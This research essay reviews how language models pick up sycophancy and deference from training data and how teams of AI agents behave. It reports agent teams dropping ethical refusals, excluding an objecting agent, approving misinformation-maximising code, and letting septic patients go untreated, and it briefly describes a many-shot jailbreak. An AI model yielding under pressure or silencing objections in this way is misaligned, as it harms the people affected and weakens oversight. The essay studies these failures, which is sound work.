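In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tested 741 checkpoints from 30 models, 504 of them from pretraining. In one of their stories, someone puts peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. The researchers wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves so that every checkpoint started from the same position. The user then either disagreed or made a neutral remark. The researchers measured yielding by how much more likely the model was to drop its verdict after the disagreement than after the neutral remark.

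In OLMo-3 7B, yielding rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps late in pretraining, when the developers added data that contained instructions. K2-Horizon 3.7B yielded from its first public checkpoint. In Apertus v1 8B, yielding stayed low until post-training, when it rose from 0.10 to 0.27. Across 29 models, the median change between the base and final versions was 0.11, and yielding rose in some models and fell in others.

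This result need not contradict Gupta and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. Gupta's team counted only complete switches away from an answer the model had got right on its own. Huang and Cai counted any change in probability on moral questions after a verdict the model had not chosen. The OLMo-3 result also shows that a pattern can appear before post-training without coming from ordinary human documents, since pretraining now includes instruction data.

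Huang and Cai also examined which stories a model yields on. They scored how well an earlier checkpoint predicts the final model's pattern across stories, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than its behaviour without pressure. In the six models they compared most closely, the base model scored at most 0.15. The checkpoint after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, scored between 0.85 and 0.98. A different assistant made from the same base scored at most 0.44. If deference to rank works the same way, pretraining might make a model generally ready to give way, and post-training might determine where it does so. This is a guess, because the users in the study had no rank.

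Checkpoints show when something changed but not why, because developers often change the data and the training settings together. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) followed a small OLMo-2 model through 37 early checkpoints and found that its layout of moral concepts took shape within 2,000 to 5,000 steps, long before its accuracy stopped improving. Measurement errors can also look like changes in the model. An earlier run had shown spikes every 5,000 steps, but these came from random numbers in the probe and disappeared once the researchers fixed the seed.

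### Training on different texts

To show that a kind of text causes a pattern, researchers have to change the training text. Mahran and Simbeck (2025), in *GPT and Prejudice*, trained an eight-layer model from scratch on 37 novels by ten women, including Jane Austen, George Eliot and the Brontës, about 7.6 million tokens. They chose these writers for their shared interest in gender, marriage, class and morality. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer and gave the model 665 short prompts, each labelled with one or more of eleven concepts. For example, "his wife" is labelled marriage, female and male.

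For each component, the researchers measured how well its activity ranked prompts with a concept above prompts without it, on a scale up to 1. The highest score was 0.74, for "male". Across all layers, 121 components responded best to "female", 80 to "marriage" and 77 each to "family" and "society". Gender, family and marriage formed a stable cluster. In the last layer, marriage was strongly linked to wealth and society but only weakly to love, which fits the novels.

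The model was trained only on these novels, so whatever it learned about marriage came from them. But without a second corpus, the study cannot show that other books would have produced different results. Some of the links also come from the labels, because a component that detects the word "wife" will connect marriage with gender in any model. Most components were also weak detectors. The layer averages were between 0.22 and 0.27, while a component that ranked prompts at random would score roughly the share of prompts with its label, which is about 0.18 if the average prompt has two labels. Class, the concept closest to rank, was peripheral, perhaps because short prompts capture it poorly. Comparing the model with one trained on sea stories of the same period, and with an untrained one, would show which links depend on these novels.

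In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did compare corpora, on a far larger scale. To test whether text about AI systems affects how a model behaves when it plays the role of one, they trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each. The models then chose between a safe and a harmful action in 4,174 scenarios. The table shows how often the base models chose the harmful action.

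| Pretraining text | Scenarios with matching added documents | Scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added documents in which AI behaves badly | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added documents in which AI behaves well | 9% | 6% |

A model guessing at random would choose the harmful action half the time, so 45 and 51 per cent are both close to chance. The fall to single figures is the solid result. The last column is the better test of that fall, because each scenario in the other column had about 2,800 added documents about similar situations for each kind of behaviour.

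The effect also persisted after post-training. When prompted to behave well, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the harmful action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. Oddly, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI also chose the harmful action less often than the ordinary model. Added training text can therefore affect the finished assistant differently from the base model.

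None of the four models was trained on the same amount of invented text about an unrelated subject. *Teach reality, not ethics* (2026) includes such a control, a neutral text with the same number of tokens, to separate the effect of the content from the effect of extra training.

The main drawback is the computing time. Each of Tice's models took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a high-end graphics processor, so the team trained only one per corpus and could not measure how much the results vary by chance. Adding documents only at the end of pretraining is much faster. When the team put the well-behaved examples only into a final billion tokens, the post-trained model chose harmful actions 15.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.2 per cent when the examples ran through all of pretraining. If training time is proportional to the number of tokens, that final stage would take under 40 hours.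 But this method can only test the effect of adding text, because it does not remove the effects of earlier training.

For institutional text, the nearest equivalent is Waight and colleagues' experiment with government-scripted news. A similar test of rank could add office letters in which juniors give way to seniors to one model's training data. A control model would be trained on the same letters with the job titles shuffled.

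### Estimating the influence of single documents

A corpus experiment requires a guess about which text matters. Influence functions instead search the training data for the documents that contributed most to a particular output. Ideally, a researcher would delete one document, retrain the model and see how much less likely the output became. Nobody can do that for millions of documents, so the method estimates the result:

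influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training document, q is the output and L is the model's prediction error on a text. The calculation has four steps:

1. Compute ∇L(q), the gradient, which lists how the error on the output would change if each of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) increased slightly.
2. Compute the same list for the document, ∇L(z).
3. Estimate how the weights would move without the document. At the end of training, the pulls of all n documents balance. Without z, the weights shift by about H⁻¹∇L(z)/n. The matrix H records how steeply the total error rises as the weights move, so a weight that other documents hold firmly in place moves little.
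4. Multiply this shift by the output's gradient, weight by weight, and add up the results. The formula leaves out the 1/n, which is the same for every document. A positive total means that the error on the output would rise without the document, so the document helped to produce it.

Suppose a model has two weights, the output's gradient is (2, 1), and documents A and B have gradients (2, 0) and (0, 3). Without H, A scores 4 and B scores 3. Now suppose H is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, meaning the training loss curves four times as sharply along the first weight as along the second. Including H divides A's score by 4 and B's by 1, so A falls to 1 and B ranks first with 3.

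Even for a small model with 120 million weights, H would have about 14 quadrillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The theory also assumes that training ran until the error could not fall any further, which is rarely true of language models.

*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested how well three approximations work. The researchers trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contained a given grammatical pattern or fact. When only the model trained on all the data had learned the pattern or fact, they checked how many of the ten sentences ranked most influential were of the kind removed from the other model's data. For patterns such as "There are few cars", the share was up to 86 per cent. For reflexives such as "himself", it was 30 per cent in the largest model, although a simple keyword search found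 such sentences every time. For facts, it was at most 35 per cent.

Some of the other sentences were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "The boy hurt himself". But in a test on Wikipedia, 22 per cent of the sentences were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Repeating all the experiments would take about 730 hours of processor time, far less than for one of Tice's models, but the method requires access to the weights and the training data.

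Deference would be harder to trace than a fact because it is spread over many letters, none of which matters much alone, and influence functions tend to miss the combined effect of a group of documents. *Concept Influence* (2026) measures influence on a chosen behaviour instead of on a single output, which suits a habit better. However, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates poorly matched the effects of actually removing or reweighting the data. A list of influential documents is therefore best treated as suggestions for what to test in a corpus experiment.

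### What would settle the overwork question

Outside researchers cannot apply any of these methods to the three models in the overwork study, because the models' developers have not released the base models, checkpoints or training data. They would first have to reproduce the effect in an open model such as OLMo-3. Comparing its base and final versions would show whether the effect depends on post-training, and checkpoints would show when it appears. Neither method could isolate Reddit's contribution, since pretraining text also includes novels, newspapers and histories of the labour movement. An influence search might rank forum threads highly just because they share words such as "manager" with the prompt.

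Only a corpus experiment could determine whether the pattern comes from the training data or from later training. One model would train on the full corpus, a second on the corpus with forum posts about work removed, and a third on the corpus with an equal quantity of other forum posts removed. All three would get the same post-training and then do both the light and the grinding tasks. The relevant measure is the difference in how radical each model is between the two tasks, because a model trained on fewer angry posts might be less radical in both.

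Suppose, with invented numbers, that grinding work raises criticism by 0.30 points in the first model, 0.10 in the second and 0.29 in the third. Forum posts about work would then account for about two-thirds of the effect. If the second model instead showed a rise of 0.29, the Reddit explanation would be wrong for that model. The version that takes less compute, which adds forum posts at the end of pretraining, could show that such posts can produce the effect, but not that they did so in Claude.

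### A base-model test of hidden differences between languages

The first method is the right way to test Powdthavee's claim that post-training hides institutional differences between languages when a dilemma explicitly mentions the institution's failure. The experiment needs several open multilingual model families. Apertus, which has public checkpoints, would suit it better than OLMo, which is mostly English. Qwen would need a separate analysis because its pretraining data includes model-written text.

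Base models do not reliably follow instructions, so the prompt should look like a questionnaire that someone is halfway through. It gives the dilemma, the question and the scale, and ends with "Answer:". The researcher reads the probability of each number from 1 to 5 and calculates the expected rating:

rating = Σ k × P(k)

The researcher tests the post-trained model with the same plain text and also in its usual chat format, to see whether the format alone changes the answers. Ratings may be higher in some languages whatever the question, so the researcher subtracts the average rating for private dilemmas in the same language, matched by whether the outcome is explicit or uncertain.

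For each model and each type of dilemma, let G be the slope of these ratings against institutional weakness, in other words how much more lenient the answers become as institutions get worse. The claim predicts that post-training reduces G mainly for explicit dilemmas:

D = (G_base,explicit − G_post,explicit) − (G_base,ambiguous − G_post,ambiguous)

The values of G in this table are illustrative:

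| What is happening | Base, explicit | Base, ambiguous | Post-trained, explicit | Post-trained, ambiguous | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training hides the differences | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Stating the facts removes the differences in any model | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Post-training creates the differences | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| There are no institutional differences | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

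The third row shows that a positive D is not enough to conclude that post-training hid a pattern. The base model must also have a clear slope for explicit dilemmas, because without one there is no pattern for post-training to hide.

A base model's poor grasp of a language could hide a real slope, so before looking at the ratings, the researcher should drop any language in which either version of the model fails factual questions about the stories. Shuffling whole languages, as in the Mantel test, would show whether D could have arisen by chance.

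The computing would cost little, far less than good translations. Sixty dilemmas in 30 languages, with eight wordings, three model families and four training stages, make 172,800 prompts, but each requires only one predicted token.

If the result supported the claim, researchers could next test which part of post-training is responsible. They could post-train the same base model twice, once with the examples about crime, corruption and ethics and once without them. If the slope for explicit dilemmas survived only in the model trained without them, those examples would be hiding the differences. If it disappeared in both models, the cause would lie elsewhere in post-training, perhaps in English-language data that pulls the answers in every language towards the English ones.

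## Testing whether teams of models behave like human organisations

To test whether a group of models is organised like an institution, researchers need to study actual groups. They usually keep the model fixed and change only the organisation, comparing one copy's results on a task with those of a team of copies. All the copies have the same weights, so any difference must come from how the team divides the work, what its members tell one another or what their role prompts contain.

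Teams also tend to write and revise much more than a single agent, and this alone could explain a difference in results. The single agent should therefore have the same tools and about as many rounds of work. It should also see any extra guidance the team's members receive, so that wording alone cannot explain the result.

### A consultancy and a software team

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built two teams of this kind in *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*. One is a consultancy in which managers, specialists and interns email one another in rounds. For example, a web search intern gathers information, and a communications director writes the proposal for the client. The other is a software team in which a project manager divides a program among several coders.

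The consultancy received ten client requests, each modelled on a case in which a US federal agency took action, such as Volkswagen's cheating in emissions tests or Seagate's unlicensed sales of hard drives to Huawei. The software team had to build a news recommender that would attract many views without spreading misinformation, using data in which the false articles tended to be the popular ones. It also had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at low cost and without missing cases.

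Each result received separate scores for business value and ethics. For the consultancy, seven LLM judges from different developers rated both from 1 to 7. The ethics scale follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how its models should behave, so it measures adherence to Anthropic's own specification. A program scored the software tasks on test data.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the single agent scored 2.92 points higher on ethics than the consultancy. Part of this gap came from refusals, which averaged 6.86. Without them, the gap was 2.27 points. The single agent's remaining proposals averaged 5.75, so the consultancy's averaged about 3.5. If the single agent refused mainly the worst requests, some of the remaining gap may be due to its proposals answering milder ones.

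The consultancy also scored higher on business value, but this result is less informative because the judges were told to mark down proposals that pivot to a more "ethical problem" than the client's. A proposal that avoids exploiting people therefore loses business points almost automatically.

To check the LLM judges, Shen and colleagues had online workers rate 74 of the Opus 4.1 proposals without knowing which system had written them. The workers rated what would happen if a company carried out the plan, so cautious wording did not count in a proposal's favour. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the single agent 0.72 and the consultancy 0.38, while the LLM judges gave 0.85 and 0.42. Both groups rated the single agent higher, but the gap was somewhat smaller in the workers' ratings. Only one person rated each proposal, so we cannot tell from the study how well people agree.

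### How a refusal gets lost

In one scenario, a bank wants to raise its lending profits by 25 per cent within 18 months. The bank explains in a letter that its most profitable customers include poorer households and some minority communities, who often refinance or pay late fees. A single Opus 4.1 agent refused to help target these people and suggested clearer loans and financial education instead. Its proposal scored 2 on business value and 7 on ethics. The consultancy proposed looking for customers in areas where households earn less than $45,000 and offering them loans with 18-month refinancing cycles. Its proposal scored 5.5 on business value and 2.5 on ethics.

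Shen and colleagues describe how objections get lost in the consulting scenarios generally. Applied to the bank, the process would run as follows:

1. One agent drafts a plan and emails it to its contacts.
2. A recipient replies that the plan is predatory lending and refuses to contribute.
3. Other agents, whose assignments are financial projections or web searches, send in their parts.
4. In the next round, the agents who are contributing email one another and leave out the one who refused.
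5. The communications director collects the contributions and writes a proposal from them.

In *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, a shorter account of the work, Shen, Zhu and colleagues add that agents that did not consider ethics sometimes ignored emails from those that did. The paper includes the resulting proposals but none of the emails, so readers cannot tell how often this happened or whether an ignored agent tried again.

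This process can reduce refusals even if no agent defers to authority. Suppose, hypothetically, that each agent independently refuses half of all requests, and that the director writes a proposal whenever at least one agent contributes. A team of five would then refuse only about 3 per cent of requests (0.5⁵). Copies of one model tend to refuse the same requests, so the real reduction would be smaller.

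The exclusion looks like how an office treats a troublemaker. Under Anagnou and Salge's tests, it could count as a punishment that sustains a norm, but only if it caused agents to change their behaviour, and Shen and colleagues do not report that it did.

The consultancy's plan also included a file of business justifications to show regulators. The models might have learned this trick from corporate documents, or the team may just have been following the bank's letter, which had asked for strategies that the bank could defend against accusations of predatory lending.

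In one run of the news recommender, an agent in the software team wrote documentation that aimed to minimise misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked articles higher the more likely they were to be misinformation. The top 50 recommendations were 88 per cent misinformation, compared with 20 per cent for the single agent. This failure looks even less like office politics; human engineers make similar mistakes when one person's work has to fit with another's. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one team's software gave figures in imperial units and another team's expected metric ones.

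### Differences between models and structures

The gap depends heavily on the model. The table shows how much lower the team scored on ethics than the single agent, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommender | 0.142 | No significant change |

Shen and colleagues suspect that Anthropic gave Opus 4.5 extra safety training for work as an agent, especially with email. Sonnet 4 showed gaps similar to those of Opus 4.1, but the two OpenAI models did not. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even by itself, so a team had less room to do worse, and GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format. OpenAI also did not train its models to follow Claude's constitution.

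The organisation's structure mattered much less. Shen and colleagues randomly generated 90 consultancies, with 3 to 16 agents in flat, hierarchical, hub-and-spoke and random arrangements. Changing the structure alone did not produce a better balance of business value and ethics, but changing the share of agents whose prompts told them to ignore ethics did affect the scores. In the software tasks, the single agent scored about 0.95 on ethics, while teams of two, four and eight scored between roughly 0.75 and 0.85.

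Having agents review one another's work did not close the gap either, although Shen and colleagues give no figures for this. Reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work without checking whether it conflicted with their own. In one case, a coder asked a reviewer to approve a strategy that maximised misinformation. The reviewer had written a more balanced version but approved the coder's without mentioning the conflict.

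### Who checks the whole system

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause of the gap. All four had also worked on the earlier study, so the two studies are not independent. They mainly suspected diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people to do less about a problem when others could also deal with it. The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané demonstrated this tendency in 1968 with participants who heard over an intercom what seemed to be somebody having a seizure. Of those who believed that they alone could hear, 85 per cent went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31 per cent of those who believed that four others were listening.

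The researchers reused the sepsis and news tasks with a manager and eight coders, and ran each version about 30 times. In the basic team, the manager assigned each coder a part of the program and nobody could send messages.

The sepsis program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so even a program that treated only 27 septic patients, the fewest that would meet the first target, would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between limiting costs and saving lives.

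The next table shows how far the basic team's safety score fell below the single agent's, in percentage points.

| Model | Sepsis | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |

The Mythos Preview team's programs missed 59 more of every 100 patients with sepsis than the single agent's programs did. Yet the same model had the smallest gap between team and single agent on the news task, so a small gap on one task doesn't reliably predict a small gap on another.

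To find out why, an LLM judge read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed that it was harming patients and tried to fix it. With most models, teams did these things less often than single agents, even though any of a team's nine agents could have done them. Across the five models, the single agent's advantage on sepsis was 24 points. Adjusting for the three behaviours reduced it to 4 points, so they account for 84 per cent of the advantage. On the news task they accounted for only 16 per cent of the gap, which was not statistically significant. Diffusion of responsibility may therefore explain most of the gap on sepsis but very little of the gap on the news task.

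Even the 84 per cent figure needs some caution. The researchers assigned the type of team at random but could only observe the behaviours, so the adjustment cannot prove that the behaviours caused the difference. The judge also received each run's final result before the transcripts. Its instructions required a quotation for every behaviour, which limits the bias but may not remove it.

In the most reliable remedy, the manager made one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change any file, and wrote a safety specification for everyone. On sepsis, this raised the team's score by 32 points, more than the single agent's lead over the team. Appointing the safety lead alone added 26 points, and the specification alone added 15. The specification hardly changed how often agents tested the program, so it probably worked by making their individual decisions more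 cautious.

Other remedies were unreliable. Reviews by colleagues, the manager or dedicated reviewers did not consistently help, even when reviewers had instructions to consider safety. A group chat helped somewhat with two models. Telling every coder to take personal responsibility for the whole system's safety did not close the gap, although giving that responsibility to one coder often did.

In the consulting tasks, an independent ethics lead brought Opus 4.1 teams above the single agent's ethics score. The researchers tested only Claude models.

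### Agents that work for different people

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that share a resource but work for different users. Their 77 scenarios involve a computing budget, a queue for adding code to a shared project, appointments at a full clinic, and group meals or trips. In each, they compared a single coordinator serving everyone with a team in which each user had a separate agent.

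The results for Claude Opus 5, with agents that could message one another, were as follows:

| Setting | Measure | Coordinator | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Code queue | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

In the meals and trips, across four models, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

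In larger teams that shared a computing budget, many agents did nothing. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted was 66 per cent in teams of four and 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. This resembles the seizure experiment only loosely, because each agent had its own user's jobs to run, so an agent that waited was failing its user as well as the group. The larger teams also faced different scenarios.

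Adding an agent to direct the others improved every team that shared the computing budget. But in the group orders, letting only a lead agent check out made almost no difference. The problem was that agents often placed the order before reading their messages. The agent placing the order had been sent the user's request in at least 94 per cent of cases, but had it in view in only 47 to 67 per cent. When Paliskara and colleagues reran Opus 5's failed orders and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73 per cent of the new orders met the request, compared with 46 per cent when they reran them without the block.

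These teams were not organisations in the full sense, because their members had no common purpose. They are still useful for comparison, since a failure that appears both in these teams and in organisations probably does not depend on workplace culture.

### Inherited habits or divided tasks

One explanation of these failures is that models working in a team may reproduce behaviour from their training text, which includes many descriptions of organisations where people stick to their own jobs and leave awkward questions to somebody else. The other main explanation is that the failures come from dividing the task. Any system that splits a task and hides the whole from its parts will miss problems that only show up in the whole, whether the parts are people, models or simple programs.

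Task division could explain much of the evidence. Neither of the two agents behind the contradictory news recommender could see the conflict from its own part of the work. An agent that orders dinner before reading its messages has a communication problem. If models had picked up office habits such as deference to a superior, a hierarchy should do worse than a flat team, but structure made little difference in Shen and colleagues' 90 consultancies.

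Task division cannot explain why agents that know about a problem leave it alone. In the sepsis study, Mythos Preview teams that discovered harm to patients were less likely to try to fix it than a single agent that discovered it. At the clinic, some urgent patients' details arrived over several calls. When Opus 5 teams failed to book one of these patients in time, the agent handling the case had every relevant fact by its last action 57 per cent of the time.

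However, agents may stay silent about a known problem because of how developers train them to behave, rather than because they learned to do so from human offices. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that developers train models to follow instructions closely, and that an agent that changes other people's work on its own initiative can also be dangerous. A coding agent that fixes only its assigned file may simply be obeying. Shen and colleagues suggest that agents trained to be helpful accommodate a colleague's bad plan and add caveats, whereas a single agent would reject it.

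Identical copies in a team can make the same choices, a further problem that human organisations mostly avoid. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents that could complete up to eight jobs with a shared resource. With one model, groups completed an average of 5.1 jobs when all nine agents received the same number in their prompts, and 7.25 when each received a different one. Overall demand for the main option hardly changed, but the different numbers helped spread the agents' choices more evenly across groups. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) found that models lost more accuracy under pressure from agents of their own family than from a mixed group.

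Developers build human features into teams of models. Schneier on Security's *AI & Humans* (2026) suggests that groups of AI agents may act like human teams partly because developers take inspiration from humans. A team of models set up as a consultancy, with partners and interns, will look like an office whatever the models have learned.

Groups of models do not always behave like groups of people. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), the same warning had opposite effects on AI agents and people. *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) repeated the bystander experiment with model agents, but a model may recognise such a famous study. The same problem applies to the conformity experiment that Bose reran. None of the three main studies had human teams do the same tasks, so they cannot show how closely model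 teams resemble human ones.

The explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Predicted result | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited office habits | Agents with office titles keep quiet about a danger they know of, and other titles change this | Titles make no difference |
| Task division | Teams fail when no agent has the whole warning, and rarely otherwise | Agents with the whole warning keep quiet |
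| Trained obedience to the assignment | Agents keep quiet under any title, unless their assignment includes raising problems | The same assignment gives different results under different titles |
| Identical copies | Teams of different models fail less often | Mixed teams fail just as often |

### An experiment with three sets of titles

The deciding experiment would keep the communication network the same and change only the agents' titles. For example, six agents could plan a town's spending on its footbridges. One agent compiles the plan, and the other five each have a file and can message only the compiler. One bridge cannot safely carry the crowd expected at a summer festival, but closing it would put the plan over budget. A program checks whether the final plan closes the bridge, so no LLM judge is needed.

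The experiment uses three sets of titles:

- Office titles, such as project manager, budget analyst and planning officer.
- Neutral labels, which are random codes such as K7 and R2.
- Engineering titles, such as chartered inspection engineer. Professional codes generally require engineers to put public safety first, even when a client or employer would prefer silence.

The prompts never mention a duty to object. Everything else, including the files, tools and instructions, stays the same. This is easy to arrange in magelab, the software that Srinivasan and colleagues released, because a single file contains every agent's role, tools and connections.

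The warning also comes in two versions. In one, a single agent's file contains both the bridge's load limit and the size of the crowd, which tests whether the agent reports a danger it can identify from its own file. In the other, the two facts are split between two agents, so neither can identify the danger alone. This tests whether the team can put the facts together.

With invented numbers, the share of plans that leave the bridge open might look like this:

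| What is happening | One file: office | One file: neutral | One file: engineers | Two files: office | Two files: neutral | Two files: engineers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task division | 5% | 5% | 5% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Trained obedience | 40% | 40% | 40% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Inherited habits | 40% | 20% | 5% | 75% | 65% | 60% |

More than one of these causes may contribute. If agents with neutral labels left the bridge open 20 per cent of the time in the one-file version, and a single agent with all the files did so only 5 per cent of the time, then something other than office titles would also be keeping agents quiet.

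The single agent should also do the task under each kind of title, because the word "engineer" may make a model more careful about bridges even when working alone. The test should therefore measure how much worse the team does than a single agent with the same kind of title. A fourth set of titles, such as structural drafter, could suggest technical knowledge without the same professional duty. If drafters speak up as often as chartered engineers, expertise is a better explanation than duty.

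Even neutral labels can affect how agents behave. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that agents split into factions according to visible labels, even when the labels were only colours. Every agent should therefore have a different code, so that no two seem to belong together. *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (2026) found that agents behaved more alike when they saw real model names than when they saw neutral identifiers, which is a reason to leave out model names.

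Position also matters. In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, reversing the order in which agents were listed recovered up to 24 points of accuracy. In an exploratory analysis in *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026), leaders whom the workers could see talked more than the workers, while hidden leaders talked less. The researcher should shuffle the order, make the compiler equally visible in every version and rotate the titles among the six positions. Otherwise an effect of being at the centre of the network could be mistaken for an effect of being a manager.

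The experiment needs about 80 independent runs for each set of titles to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 40 to 20 per cent. Detecting a fall from 40 to 30 per cent with the same chance takes about 350 runs per set. The runs should cover many dangers and plans, not just one bridge.

If giving models job titles changes their behaviour, the effect could still come from post-training. Researchers could test this by, for example, removing accounts of engineers who objected to unsafe plans from an open model's pretraining text, retraining the model, and checking whether the effect shrinks.

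Human teams should do the task too, with the same files and the same limits on who can message whom. Some teams should be made up of office staff and others of practising engineers. If both kinds of team leave the bridge open as often as the models do when the warning is split between two files, the models could fail that version without having inherited anything.

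## Judging whether an inherited pattern is a safety problem

Even if experiments showed that a model corrects a director less often than an intern, and that it learned to do so from office correspondence, someone would still have to decide whether to remove the pattern. One view is that such patterns merely reflect the training data and that a useful assistant needs them. Another is that their origin does not excuse them, because a model acts on what it learned, and does so in far more workplaces than any one office could influence. A third is that the roles and checks of inherited institutions could help keep AI systems safe.

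### A reflection of the data

To be useful, an assistant has to reproduce some of the ways people behave in institutions. Someone writing to a judge needs the usual form of address, and a nurse rehearsing a difficult conversation with a senior doctor needs the model to play the doctor believably. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* therefore separates realism from safety, counting a superior's frequent "we" as realism and a subordinate's compliance with an unsafe request as a risk.

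If a pattern only reflects what people do, models should show it about as strongly as people do. *HireWatch* (Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt, 2026) is a rare study that allows this comparison. It asked 18 models to pick 25 questions for a job interview from a bank of 200. Fifty of the questions, such as "Are you pregnant?", were unlawful under US employment law. Some prompts added a memo, such as a company policy listing areas interviewers had to assess. Human resources professionals did the same task.

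The share of the professionals' choices that were unlawful rose from 1.2 per cent without a memo to 11.6 per cent with the policy memo. Nine of the 18 models exceeded 11.6 per cent, and six of those exceeded 20 per cent. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, tested with its reasoning switched off, went from 0 to 63.4 per cent, compared with the 25 per cent expected from picking at random. The other nine models made unlawful choices less often than the professionals, so neither group of models closely reflects the professionals' behaviour.

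The models probably knew the law but gave the policy memo priority over it. An instruction that named the relevant laws typically cut the unlawful share under the memo by about 11 percentage points, and supplying the full legal text reduced it almost no further. Post-training could explain why the models put the memo first, since a memo is an instruction.

### Acting on what the text contained

Rigby, Saremi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Storyteller in the Model* that models absorb story patterns such as heroes, underdogs and rising tension from human writing, and that these patterns gradually pull long conversations away from what the user wanted. The argument would apply equally well to office habits.

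Rigby and colleagues draw their evidence from a review of other studies, and it is weakest on the claim about long conversations. For that claim they cite an attack that fills a prompt with examples of forbidden behaviour until the model copies them, which shows the influence of the prompt and not of stories in the training data. In the conversations between superiors and subordinates, the effect of rank on compliance did not grow as the exchange went on. Rigby and colleagues also acknowledge that post-training may change a model so much that nobody can safely attribute its behaviour to the original text.

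Uncertainty about which stage of training produced a pattern matters more to whoever has to fix the model than to a job applicant, who suffers the same harm from an unlawful question wherever the pattern came from.

When many firms share one model, they can all have the same bad habit, even if the average harm is no greater. If each of 1,000 firms has a 10 per cent chance of employing a recruiter who asks unlawful questions, about 100 firms will ask them, and an applicant can try the other 900. If all 1,000 firms instead use one model with a 10 per cent chance of asking such questions habitually, the expected number of offending firms is still 100, but the actual number will be either none or all of them. Applicants have nowhere else to go if the model has the habit, though a single update could then fix every firm at once.

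### Institutions as a resource

In their *Science* essay *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) draw a hopeful conclusion from the idea that models are built from human social life. They compare training on people's ratings to a parent correcting a child, and argue that one-to-one correction cannot cover billions of agents. They instead propose "institutional alignment", building lasting roles and rules for agents to work within. A courtroom works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles, whoever fills them. Likewise, an agent's identity would matter less than whether it performs its role.

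The proposal also has AI systems check one another, with people holding some of the roles. A labour department's system might audit a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination, and a system in the judicial branch might examine whether an executive agency's risk assessments meet constitutional standards.

In their essay, Evans and colleagues take the idea of institutional alignment from Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and pastures. Ostrom found that communities can prevent overuse through their own rules on membership, monitoring, punishment and disputes, so cooperation need not depend on everybody's good character. Evans and colleagues take the idea of institutional templates, such as courts and markets, that outlast the people in them from North. They take the principle that power must check power from the *Federalist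 Papers*, the eighteenth-century essays in defence of the US constitution. They cite each of these works only briefly and do not say what would replace, for example, a village's power to punish a member who takes too many fish.

For enforcement, *Institutional AI* (2026) draws on two decades of research into "electronic institutions", in which software mediates between agents, applies rules to their actions and imposes sanctions. Agents do not need to have absorbed any norms from text, because the software enforces the rules from outside.

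Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, shares the aim but warns that principles from human institutions may not work for AI agents. Human institutions rely on lasting identities and reputations. A judge who takes bribes risks prison and losing their career, but an operator can delete a corrupt agent and start a copy under another name. Törnberg would therefore hold operators responsible, whether people or organisations, and keep records of what each agent did and which model it used.

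Agents built on the same model may also make the same mistakes, which weakens checks and balances. If two auditors each miss a share p of discriminatory algorithms, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, then:

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

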